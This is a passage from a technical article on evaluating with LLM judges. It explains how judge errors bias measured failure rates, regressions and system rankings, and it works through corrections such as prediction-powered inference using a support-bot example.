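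### Testing a judge with small edits

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges ignore harmless edits and react to harmful ones. The property they chose, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, can change with a small edit. Some harmful edits broadened the claim, for example by extending it to a larger population. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed formatting, word order or tone.

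Models from one family wrote the edits, a second family checked them, and a third set of models served as judges. Three people who didn't know which sentence was edited then decided whether the edit made the sentence claim more. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to be harmful and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

Each of seven judges graded the claims, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict stable on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of harmful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of harmful edits. The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often (38%) than edits that made it more confident (26%), and they detected a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. If a support bot turned "refunds usually arrive within five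 days" into "refunds arrive within five days", a judge like these would probably miss the difference.

The 32% shouldn't be applied to other judges or tasks, because most of the seven judges were small or cheap models, and a judge may detect a change without moving its grade past the cut-off. But the method works well elsewhere. The shop could take 50 correct replies, change the deadline in each, and count how many of the errors the judge catches. It should also reword 50 replies without changing their meaning and count how many the judge flags, since a judge that flags everything would catch every wrong deadline.

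Small edits also help with the weakness that Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictors exposed in public label sets. Those predictors compared two answers using features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Attempts to remove these clues can backfire. RewardBench limits the length of its chosen answers so that judges can't succeed by picking the longer one, but picking the shorter one is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which presents each pair in three styles, did better, and the surface predictor was right only 54.7% of the time.

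A judge's agreement with people should therefore be compared with that of a surface predictor as well as a coin toss. On MT-Bench, the predictor matched 67% of human votes and Norman and colleagues' judges matched 79% to 85%, though the samples weren't identical. The judges clearly use more than formatting, but their lead over the predictor is 11 to 18 points, compared with about 29 to 35 over a coin toss. The overlap between the judges and the predictor isn't all bias, because good answers may also be better laid out.

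### Easy questions and hard ones

Agreement can be high because the question was easy. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three law students and three LLM judges then rated the model's reasoning.

When asked whether each of four steps of the legal argument was present, the students answered yes 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt. A judge that always answered yes would have matched them almost every time but had a kappa of zero. The harder question was how thoroughly the model had argued each step compared with the Court, on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall, the judges were consistent but aligned only weakly with the students, and Raina and colleagues concluded that the judges were not a valid substitute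 for human evaluation.

Yet on the harder question, the judges' average scores put the prompts in the same order as the students' did. The students rated a prompt written by a legal expert highest (4.45), one based on the Court's official guide second (4.22) and a plain prompt last (3.95). The judges' averages were lower, at 4.13, 4.00 and 3.61. Three prompts have only six possible orders, so the match could be luck. Still, scattered mistakes on single items can cancel out in an average, so weak item-level agreement doesn't make a judge unsuitable for every use.

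People and judges may also struggle with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 17 small open models and eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They used a statistical model to estimate each summary's quality, each rater's strictness and how harshly raters scored each criterion. They measured how far the actual ratings were from the statistical model's predictions, and treated a large distance as a sign that the case was hard to judge.

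Human and LLM estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for hardness. Restricting the comparison to expert raters and larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness was only 0.09. Judges had more trouble rating whether a summary was faithful to its article, while people had more trouble rating whether it was coherent. So if the shop sends people only the replies its staff tend to disagree on, it may miss many that are hard for the judge. All the judges had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger ones may have trouble with different items.

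### What good agreement supports

Suppose a judge agrees with careful raters about as well as they agree with one another, on a fresh random sample of the replies it will score, and clearly beats a surface predictor. The shop then has good reason to trust one of its verdicts about as much as one employee's. That is enough for low-stakes uses, such as marking drafts for a colleague to check. An agreement test is also an easy way to find a judge that misapplies the rubric.

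Passing the alternative annotator test doesn't show which way a judge's errors go, even if the judge is more accurate than any employee. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are faulty. Each employee misses five faults and wrongly flags five good replies, and so reports 20 faults. The judge makes only eight mistakes, but all are missed faults, so it reports 12. With enough replies like these, the judge would pass the test and still understate the failure rate by 8 percentage points.

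Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on different systems. Suppose the shop tests a judge on 500 replies from its old bot and 500 from its new one, and 20% of each bot's replies are faulty. The judge misses 20 faults from the old bot and 80 from the new one, and makes no other mistakes. Its overall agreement is 90%, but it reports a failure rate of 16% for the old bot and 4% for the new one. The new bot appears to fail a quarter as often as the old one, when their failure rates are the same. A judge that favours text from its own model family could make this kind of error.

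Finally, the agreement may come from easy pairs. Suppose staff compare 100 pairs of replies, and in 80 of them one reply is obviously bad. The judge agrees with staff on 78 of those pairs but on only 12 of the 20 close ones, for a total of 90 out of 100. If the bot's drafts for a customer are usually all decent, most of the pairs it judges will be close, and on those it agreed with staff only 60% of the time. The shop should label more close pairs and report agreement on them separately, since 12 out of 20 is hard to tell from guessing.

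## Estimating rates and relationships from judge labels

A shop that wants to know what share of last month's replies was faulty needs an accurate overall rate, but it can tolerate wrong verdicts on single replies. Judge B reported only half the true failure rate because all its mistakes were missed faults. But a team that knows how often a judge misses faults can estimate how many it missed and add them back.

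### Correcting an observed rate

Some of the replies a judge flags are faulty, and the rest are false alarms. With "faulty" as the positive class, the share it flags is therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Grouping the terms that contain the true rate turns this into

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

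and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect screening tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. Judge B flags 10% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 1.00, so the corrected rate is (0.10 + 1 − 1)/(0.50 + 1 − 1) = 20%, which matches the true rate. The correction still works when the bot changes. After the shop fixed its bot and the true rate fell to 5%, Judge A flagged 9.7% of replies and Judge B flagged 2.5%, and the formula corrects both to 5%.

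By the same algebra, a judge's misses and false alarms cancel at only one failure rate, (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). For A this is 0.0625/0.3125, or 20%, which was the shop's original failure rate. A overstates lower failure rates and understates higher ones. B never raises a false alarm, so it understates every failure rate above zero.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags have nothing to do with faults. Because the formula divides by J, it also magnifies every uncertainty in the numbers that go into it. In its simplest form, the variance of the corrected rate is

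[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* judged replies, and θ is the corrected rate. Sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration sample of *m*₁ faulty and *m*₀ sound replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

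Suppose judge B labels 10,000 replies and staff label a random 200 of them. Staff find 40 faulty replies, of which B caught 20. The corrected rate is 20%, with a margin of about 6.3 percentage points. The staff labels alone give the same rate, 40 of 200, with a margin of only 5.5 points, so using the judge's 10,000 labels made the estimate slightly less precise.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when correcting a judge's labels beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can label unlimited replies, both must be at least about 85% when half the replies are faulty. By the same formula, the minimum is about 89% when a fifth are faulty and 96% when a twentieth are. In a test of seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, none was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came nearer. On AlpacaEval,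 an easier set of comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Reporting the raw rate is still worse. In the same work's simulations, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

### Error rates borrowed from another system

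The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the replies it is now labelling as it had on the calibration sample. Teams are tempted to assume this because it lets them pay for human labels once and reuse them for every later bot.

Suppose the shop buys a new bot that also fails on 20% of replies, but whose faults are easier to spot. On this bot's replies, B's sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is still 1.00, so B flags 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% of them. If the shop corrects this figure using the old sensitivity of 0.50, it estimates a failure rate of 0.14/0.50 = 28%. The correction has turned a 6-point underestimate into an 8-point overestimate.

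Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much judges vary in this way. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The values of J were:

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
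| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

A team that checked Gemma 4 31B on maths would have had good reason to reuse its error rates, but doing the same in biology would have been badly wrong. J was so close to zero there that even error rates measured on the right model helped little, and the corrected intervals for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Errors that differ between systems are even more harmful when a team compares those systems.

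Fiedler recommends measuring J on each system, with an interval, before reusing any error rates. Teams should also check sensitivity and specificity separately, since both can change while J stays the same. For example, a judge might have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each on the old bot, but 0.90 and 0.70 on the new one, so J is 0.60 for both. If the new bot fails on 20% of replies, the judge flags 42% of replies, and correcting that figure with the old bot's error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 37%.

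### Prediction-powered inference

The safer course is to collect fresh labels on the replies in question, and once a team has those, it no longer needs sensitivity and specificity at all. It can measure the judge's net error directly. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and for the new bot it goes as follows:

1. The judge labels all 10,000 replies.
2. The shop draws 200 of them at random, and staff label these. The judge flags 14% of the other 9,800.
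3. Staff find 42 of the 200 faulty (21%), and the judge flagged 29 of the 200 (14.5%). The judge's measured error is therefore −6.5 percentage points.
4. The shop subtracts this error from the judge's rate on the other replies: 14% − (−6.5%) = 20.5%.

In general,

estimate = average judge label on the *N* unlabelled items + average of (human label − judge label) on the *n* labelled items

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate as

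variance of the judge's labels/*N* + variance of (human label − judge label)/*n*

The first part is tiny because *N* is large. The second is small if the judge and the staff rarely disagree. Here the judge missed 13 faults among the 200 replies and raised no false alarms, so the variance of the difference is 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.061. The margin of error is 3.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 21% with a margin of 5.6 points.

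The estimate can also be written as the human rate plus an adjustment for an unlucky sample. Staff found 21% faulty, but the judge flagged slightly more replies in the sample (14.5%) than elsewhere (14%), which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average. The adjustment takes half a point off. If the judge is poor, this hint is worth less, so a refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

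21% + λ × (14% − 14.5%)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the human and judge labels, divided by the variance of the judge's labels and by (1 + *n*/*N*). For the new bot, this is about 0.9. For a judge with J near zero, λ falls towards zero, so a useless judge barely affects the estimate. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

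*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, even the unweighted version of prediction-powered inference has a strictly smaller variance than the rate correction. For judge B on the old bot, with 200 labels, the margin is 4.2 points for prediction-powered inference, compared with 6.3 for the rate correction and 5.5 for the labels alone. The rate correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and discards the information a random sample gives about the failure rate itself.

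Prediction-powered inference needs no assumption about how accurate the judge is or which replies it gets wrong, but the labelled replies must be a random sample of the ones the shop wants to know about. If staff label flagged replies more often than others, the average in the second part has to weight each reply by the inverse of its probability of being labelled.

The interval also requires enough labels to include some disagreements between staff and the judge. If staff label 30 replies and agree with the judge on all of them, the estimated variance of the difference is zero, and the formula gives an interval that is far too narrow. A judge that gets 5% of all replies wrong would still agree with staff on all 30 about one time in five.

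A team may be tempted to reuse last month's measured error here too. On the old bot, judge B reported 10 points too few, so the shop might simply add 10 points from then on. Sometimes this works better than reusing the old error rates and sometimes much worse:

| | True rate | Judge B reports | Corrected with old error rates | Corrected by adding 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
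| Old bot after the fix, sensitivity still 0.50 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| New bot, sensitivity 0.70 | 20% | 14% | 28% | 24% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors the rate correction because, as the second row shows, it remains valid when only the share of faulty replies changes, while a reused difference doesn't. If the shop has a freshly labeled random sample, prediction-powered inference is the better default. If it has only old labels, the rate correction is better provided the judge treats faulty and sound replies as it did before, which nobody can check without new labels.

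*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers another option for teams with very few human labels. It estimates the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together, by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. It also confines the judge's two error rates to a plausible range, by default a 75% credible interval from the labelled items. This stops a few odd labels from pulling the estimate to an extreme, but it introduces bias if the true error rates lie outside the range. Mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, fell by up to about 9% against comparable methods, and by up to about 30% when the method also fitted separate error rates for items on which the judge was more or less confident. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. A reduction of 9% at best seems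 modest for an estimate that can be biased, so the version that separates items by confidence is more interesting.

### Scores in place of yes-or-no labels

Many judges give a score, and reducing it to "faulty" or "sound" discards information. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) keep the score and learn how it relates to the scores of a more expensive rater, which they call the oracle. They had five systems answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena: Llama 3.3 70B, a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version set up to give bad, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, judged every answer. The oracle also scored every answer, so they could hide most of its scores and test how well different methods recovered each system's average oracle score.

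The calibration uses the small share of answers that have both scores to fit a curve that predicts the oracle's score from the judge's. A higher judge score can never predict a lower oracle score. If answers that the judge scores at 0.9 average 0.75 from the oracle, the curve replaces 0.9 with about 0.75. The curve can also account for answer length, since the same judge score may correspond to a lower oracle score on a long answer. The method then applies the curve to all the answers and, as in prediction-powered inference, adds back the average error that remains on the labelled ones.

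In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals built on the judge's raw scores never contained the true average. These intervals account only for variation in which prompts were sampled, and they narrow as the judge scores more answers. The raw averages were typically off by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and calibration cut that error by 72%.

Even with calibrated scores, intervals contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time when the calculation treated the fitted curve as exact. With 1,000 answers and oracle scores for 5% of them, uncertainty about the curve accounted for about 90% of the total variance. Landesberg and Narayan therefore resample the data 2,000 times and refit the curve each time, which raised coverage to between 93% and 99%. A team that calibrates its judge on 50 labels and then reports an interval that accounts only for the sampling of 1,000 answers is also treating the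 curve as exact.

They also tested their method under the shift that made the reused difference above fail. In a separate set of about 10,000 paired answers, the first answer was better about half the time. When they calibrated on samples where this share was 30% or 70%, their method's estimates were 14 points too low or too high, while the rate correction stayed within one point on average.

#### The audit that caught the bad system

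Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve only on answers from the first Llama model. Before reusing it on another system, they check it against a small sample of oracle scores from that system, and recommend using 50 to 200 scores. If the average difference between the oracle scores and the curve's predictions is clearly not zero, the curve fails for that system, and the team should refit it or decline to report an average.

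Three of the other four systems passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge rated its answers 0.31 too high on average. An error that large, in a system designed to be bad, is easy to catch. In a more realistic test, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code for short programming tasks, and automatic tests determined whether the code worked. The judge's calibrated scores were 0.065 too high, and the audit detected this too.

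The audit can miss smaller errors. If single answers typically differ from the curve by 0.2, an average over 100 labels has a margin of error of about 0.04. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A judge that scores long answers too high and short ones too low may pass the audit and still mislead a team that cares about one of those groups.

#### Who the oracle was

The oracle in the Chatbot Arena experiment was GPT-5, and no person rated the answers. Landesberg and Narayan report that their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, where the true value is the average score GPT-5 would have given. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, both made by OpenAI, overrate the same kind of answer, calibration will preserve the error and the audit can't detect it.

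This hardly affects the statistical lesson that raw-score intervals fail, and properly calibrated ones succeed, for whichever ratings a team chooses as its target. But the experiment doesn't establish how well GPT-4.1 nano can stand in for people, or how many human labels a team would need. People probably disagree more than repeated runs of one model do, and noisier labels make both the curve and the audit less precise. The programming test is better evidence of validity because passing a test is a fact about the code, but it covers a much narrower task.

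The claimed savings need similar caution. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of answers, the method ordered 99% of system pairs correctly and cost 14 times less than having GPT-5 score everything. A comparison with the same 5% of GPT-5 scores and no judge would be more useful, because telling apart two systems that differ a lot doesn't take 5,000 expensive scores.

### How many human labels a judge can save

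Dorner and colleagues made that comparison in general terms. They asked how many human labels a team would need without a judge to match the precision it gets from *n* human labels and unlimited judge labels. If the answer is 2*n*, adding the judge improves precision as much as doubling the number of human labels.

The best possible multiplier is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. The judge's labels can explain a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels, and human labels are needed for the rest. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and random sampling, no unbiased method does better, and that prediction-powered inference with the best λ achieves this multiplier. Once the judge has labeled a large number of items, running it on more doesn't help.

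They then prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but makes at least as many mistakes as the system it is judging, ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most 2.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a bot fails on 100 of 1,000 replies and its judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, all of the mistakes are false alarms, so the judge flags the 100 faulty replies and 100 sound ones. The 800 replies it passes are then all sound, but a flagged reply is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Before judging, the variance of the labels was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Afterwards it is 0.25 among the fifth of replies that the judge flagged and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.05. Each human label is therefore as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels would be without the judge. With rarer failures and equally rare mistakes, this multiplier rises towards 2 but never exceeds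 it.

More generally, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could at most quadruple the value of a label. Many judges don't get near their limit. Judges A and B, for example, made half as many mistakes as the old bot, but their multipliers were 1.9 and 1.8.

A judge's multiplier can therefore fall as the product improves. After the shop fixed its bot, only 5% of replies were faulty, but judge A still flagged 6.25% of the sound ones. Its multiplier dropped from 1.9 to about 1.35, although the judge had not got worse and its agreement with people had gone up.

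High agreement between a judge and human labelers doesn't guarantee that a team will need fewer human labels. If a bot fails on 2.5% of replies and a judge flags a random 2.5%, the judge's labels agree with the human labels 95% of the time and give exactly the right failure rate. But its flags are unrelated to the actual failures, so ρ is zero, and a team that has to verify the rate needs as many human labels as it would without the judge.

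Dorner and colleagues checked the bound on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the judge's own answers served as the answer key, the multiplier stayed below 2, and was often much lower, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's multiplier came close to 2 for some systems but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier a little, to slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

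Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. Its most doubtful assumption is that judging is as hard as doing the task. This is true if a judge has to answer an exam question itself to mark it. But a judge with the refund policy in its prompt may find a wrong deadline much more easily than the bot can write a good reply, which makes a larger saving possible. For tasks with no known shortcut for checking the answer, and for new models that are better than any available judge, a team can expect to halve its labelling bill at best.

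### Judge labels in a regression

Researchers also use judge labels to study relationships between variables. A shop might test whether its bot's long replies are faulty more often than its short ones by regressing the judge's label on reply length. If replies are grouped only as long or short, the coefficient is the difference between the two groups in the share of replies the judge labels faulty.

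If the judge is equally accurate on both groups, its errors shrink the measured difference between them. Subtracting one group's measured rate from the other's cancels the false-alarm rate and leaves the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose 30% of long replies and 10% of short ones are faulty. Judge A, with a J of 0.69, flags 26.9% of the long replies and 13.1% of the short ones, a difference of about 14 points instead of 20. The direction is right, but a small real effect may no longer be statistically significant.

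Errors that depend on length are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 10% of short replies and 10% of long replies are faulty, and the judge's only error is to miss 40% of the faults in long replies. Its labels then give a fault rate of 10% for short replies and 6% for long ones, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that longer replies are safer. If the groups are equally large, the judge still agrees with people on 98% of replies, which would look excellent in a validation report.

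A significance test does not protect against this error, and collecting more judge labels makes a false positive more likely. At the usual 5% level, a test on these labels would find the non-existent difference in about 18% of studies with 100 replies per group, 65% of studies with 500, and nearly all studies with 5,000.

The judge's label can also be the explanatory variable, for instance if the shop wants to know whether a faulty reply drives customers away. Suppose 60% of customers return after a sound reply and 40% after a faulty one, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to who returns once the reply's true quality is accounted for. Of the 200 replies that A flags on the old bot, 50 are sound, so 45% of those customers return, compared with 58.75% of the others. The measured effect is again about 14 points instead of the true 20. With B it is 18 points, because every reply B flags is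 faulty and the faults it misses are mixed in with 800 sound replies. B is therefore the better judge when the label is the explanatory variable, though it was the worse one when the label was the outcome, because its J of 0.50 would have halved the difference.

#### Correcting the coefficient

The political scientist Naoki Egami and colleagues developed a remedy for such problems called design-based supervised learning. People label a random subset of items, each with a known probability of selection, π. When the judge's label is the outcome, the researcher replaces it with

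judge label + (human label − judge label)/π

for the items people labelled, and keeps the judge's label for the others. The regression then uses these new values.

Suppose π is 10%. A faulty reply that the judge passed gets the value 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10 if staff labelled it, and 0 if they didn't. There is a one in ten chance of the first value and a nine in ten chance of the second, so the average is 1, which is the human label. The average equals the human label for every reply, whatever its length and however the judge's errors arise, so the coefficient is right on average without anyone having to model the errors.

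In the example with 5,000 replies per group, staff would label about 500 long replies and find about 20 faults that the judge missed. Each counts as 10 faults, which adds 200 to the 300 long replies the judge flagged. The total is 500 in 5,000, or 10%, the same as for short replies, so the false effect disappears. The margin of error on the difference grows from about 1 point to 2 because it now accounts for the judge's mistakes. With staff labels alone, it would have been nearly 4.

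Labels from an earlier agreement study can't replace a random sample here unless the researcher knows how likely each item was to be in that study. When the judge's label is an explanatory variable, the correction has to go into the equations that determine the coefficient, because squaring a value such as 10 would distort those equations.

Without such a correction, the choice of judge can decide the result. Two models, or two prompts for one model, may each agree with people on 95% of replies but make different mistakes, so that long replies look safer under one and riskier under the other. Researchers have begun to use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that arise from such choices. Some people may try several prompts until the effect becomes significant, but a researcher who tries only one can reach the same false result by bad luck. Choosing the judge and its prompt before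 looking at the relationship removes the temptation to keep trying prompts, but only human labels from both groups can reveal the error.

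## Comparing and ranking systems

A shop choosing between two support bots only needs to know which one is better, not the exact failure rate of either. A judge that scores many individual replies wrong may still rank the bots correctly.

### Why a weak judge can rank well

In this section, sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails.

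Suppose 80% of the new bot's replies are good, compared with 70% of the old bot's, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.75 on both. The judge passes 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of the new bot's replies and 60% of the old bot's. It misjudges one reply in four and halves the 10-point gap, but it ranks the bots correctly. With 5,000 replies from each bot, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.9 points, so the 5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

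Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank real systems. They had 48 judges score answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Forty were LLM judges, made by giving ten models four judging prompts each, and eight were reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single quality score. They then used Kendall's τ to compare each judge's ranking with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. When there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

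The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a τ of 0.83, so it disagreed with people about roughly one pair of systems in twelve. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests verdicts on single pairs of answers, were not always better at ranking systems. The method of asking for a verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score generally worked better than asking the judge to compare each answer with one from GPT-4.

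The human votes came from different prompts than the ones the judges saw. Gera and colleagues argue that the two sets of prompts are similar, but the difference may still explain some of the disagreement between the judges and the human voters. If so, 0.83 is too low an estimate of how well the best judge ranks systems.

Averaging also helps when the human ratings are noisy. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three LLM judges rate the models' answers on five traits, such as caution and verbosity. On single answers, people agreed only modestly with one another, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, people's averages correlated with the judges' at 0.51 across the five traits. The two results aren't directly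 comparable, because the first measures agreement only among people. Noise left in people's averages capped any correlation with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so 0.51 indicates stronger agreement than it would if the maximum were 1.

The same noise in human ratings can make a judge look biased. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But people's average ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.79, so most of the difference could be due to that noise.

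### Judges that exaggerate the gaps

Many judges are more decisive than people. When voters preferred the better of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues found that more decisive judges tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55). This makes sense because random error is less likely to hide a wider gap.

*EuroExec* (2026), a study of how well models handle executives' decisions, found that its judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, overrated the best models and underrated the worst. The judge's scores correlated with human scores more strongly than the human evaluators' scores did with one another. This doesn't show that the judge represents the average person better than a human evaluator does, because widening the gaps between models relative to the noise in single scores raises the correlation, even though stretching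 all the scores equally wouldn't change it.

A decisive judge helps find the better bot but exaggerates how much better it is. If customers would prefer the new bot's reply 55% of the time and the judge picks it 65% of the time, the shop may pay for an improvement that few customers notice.

### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The argument for averaging depends on the judge being equally accurate on every system. Suppose 63% of the old bot's replies and 65% of the new bot's are good, a real gain of 2 percentage points. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on both.

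| | Truly good | Judge's sensitivity | Judge passes | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63% | 0.90 | 58.55% | |
| New bot, same sensitivity | 65% | 0.90 | 60.25% | 1.7 points |
| New bot, lower sensitivity | 65% | 0.87 | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

If the judge treats both bots alike, the gain shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.7, which is harmless. If it recognizes 3 percentage points fewer of the new bot's good replies, perhaps because the new bot writes more briefly, the better bot appears to be slightly worse. In general,

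measured gain = *J* × true gain + new pass rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − new pass rate) × change in specificity

Here *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1 on the old bot, the new pass rate is the true share of good replies from the new bot, and the changes are from the old bot to the new one. For the last row, the measured gain is 0.85 × 2.0 + 0.65 × (−3) = 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points. A drop in sensitivity of about 2.6 points would reduce the measured gain to zero. Errors can also favour the new bot. If its bad replies are so well written that the judge's specificity falls by 5 points, while sensitivity stays the same, the measured gain is 1.7 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.45 points.

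Scoring more replies narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the judge's bias. With 1,000 replies from each bot, the measured change of −0.25 has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the shop can see that the result is uncertain. With 10,000, the interval runs from −1.6 to 1.1, which excludes the true gain of 2.0. With a million, the interval lies entirely below zero, so the shop can be very confident that there was a loss when there was actually a gain.

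Overall agreement would give little warning here, at 92% on the old bot's replies and 90% on the new bot's.

Differences of this size are realistic. *Know Thy Judge* tested judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful and found that small changes, such as a different writing style, could raise the share of harmful outputs they missed by as much as 24 percentage points. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that when only one of two maths solutions was correct, judges were biased towards the one from the stronger model. It suggests that better models write more convincingly, even when they are wrong. A judge with this bias would often rank a strong and a weak model correctly, but could rank them wrongly on a particular task where the weak model had overtaken the strong one.

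Gera and colleagues also found errors specific to particular systems, even after correcting for decisiveness. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B and often ranked it first. An older version of GPT-4 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

A team can deal with this by measuring the judge's error on each system separately. Suppose the shop uses prediction-powered inference with a random sample of human labels from each bot, and the judge has scored a very large number of replies. The shop then needs about 1,700 labels per bot to get the margin on this comparison down to 2 points. With human labels alone it would need about 4,400 per bot, so using the judge reduces the labeling by about 60%. The reduction can exceed half because this judge makes far fewer mistakes than the bots do. Checking only that the judge is equally sensitive to both bots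 would still take roughly 1,350 labels per bot to measure the difference in sensitivity to within 3 points.

### What happens when a team swaps the judge

A team without human labels can't measure these errors, so it may repeat the comparison with a second judge from another company. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how much reassurance this provides. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the main results.

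Han and Kim used 4,000 comparisons, or "battles", from Chatbot Arena in which the user had picked a winner. The battles covered nine systems and 33 pairs of systems. Five judges compared the same answers in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order. In 23 of the 33 pairs, users' votes favoured one system by a statistically significant margin, which made it possible to check whether each judge also found a significant winner and whether it was the same one.

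| Judge | Kappa with single votes | τ with voters' ranking | Winners found in the 23 pairs | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median τ above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median τ was only 0.67, so their prediction about rankings failed. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means the judge reversed two pairs, and a τ of 0.17 means it reversed 15.

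The kappas understate how often the judges agreed with users. The researchers excluded battles that users had called a tie, but they still recorded ties for the judges in 12% to 22% of battles, nearly always because a judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses. Each of these ties counted as a disagreement. If votes and verdicts were split evenly between the two sides, Flash-Lite matched about 70% of the votes when it picked a winner, and Luna about 54%.

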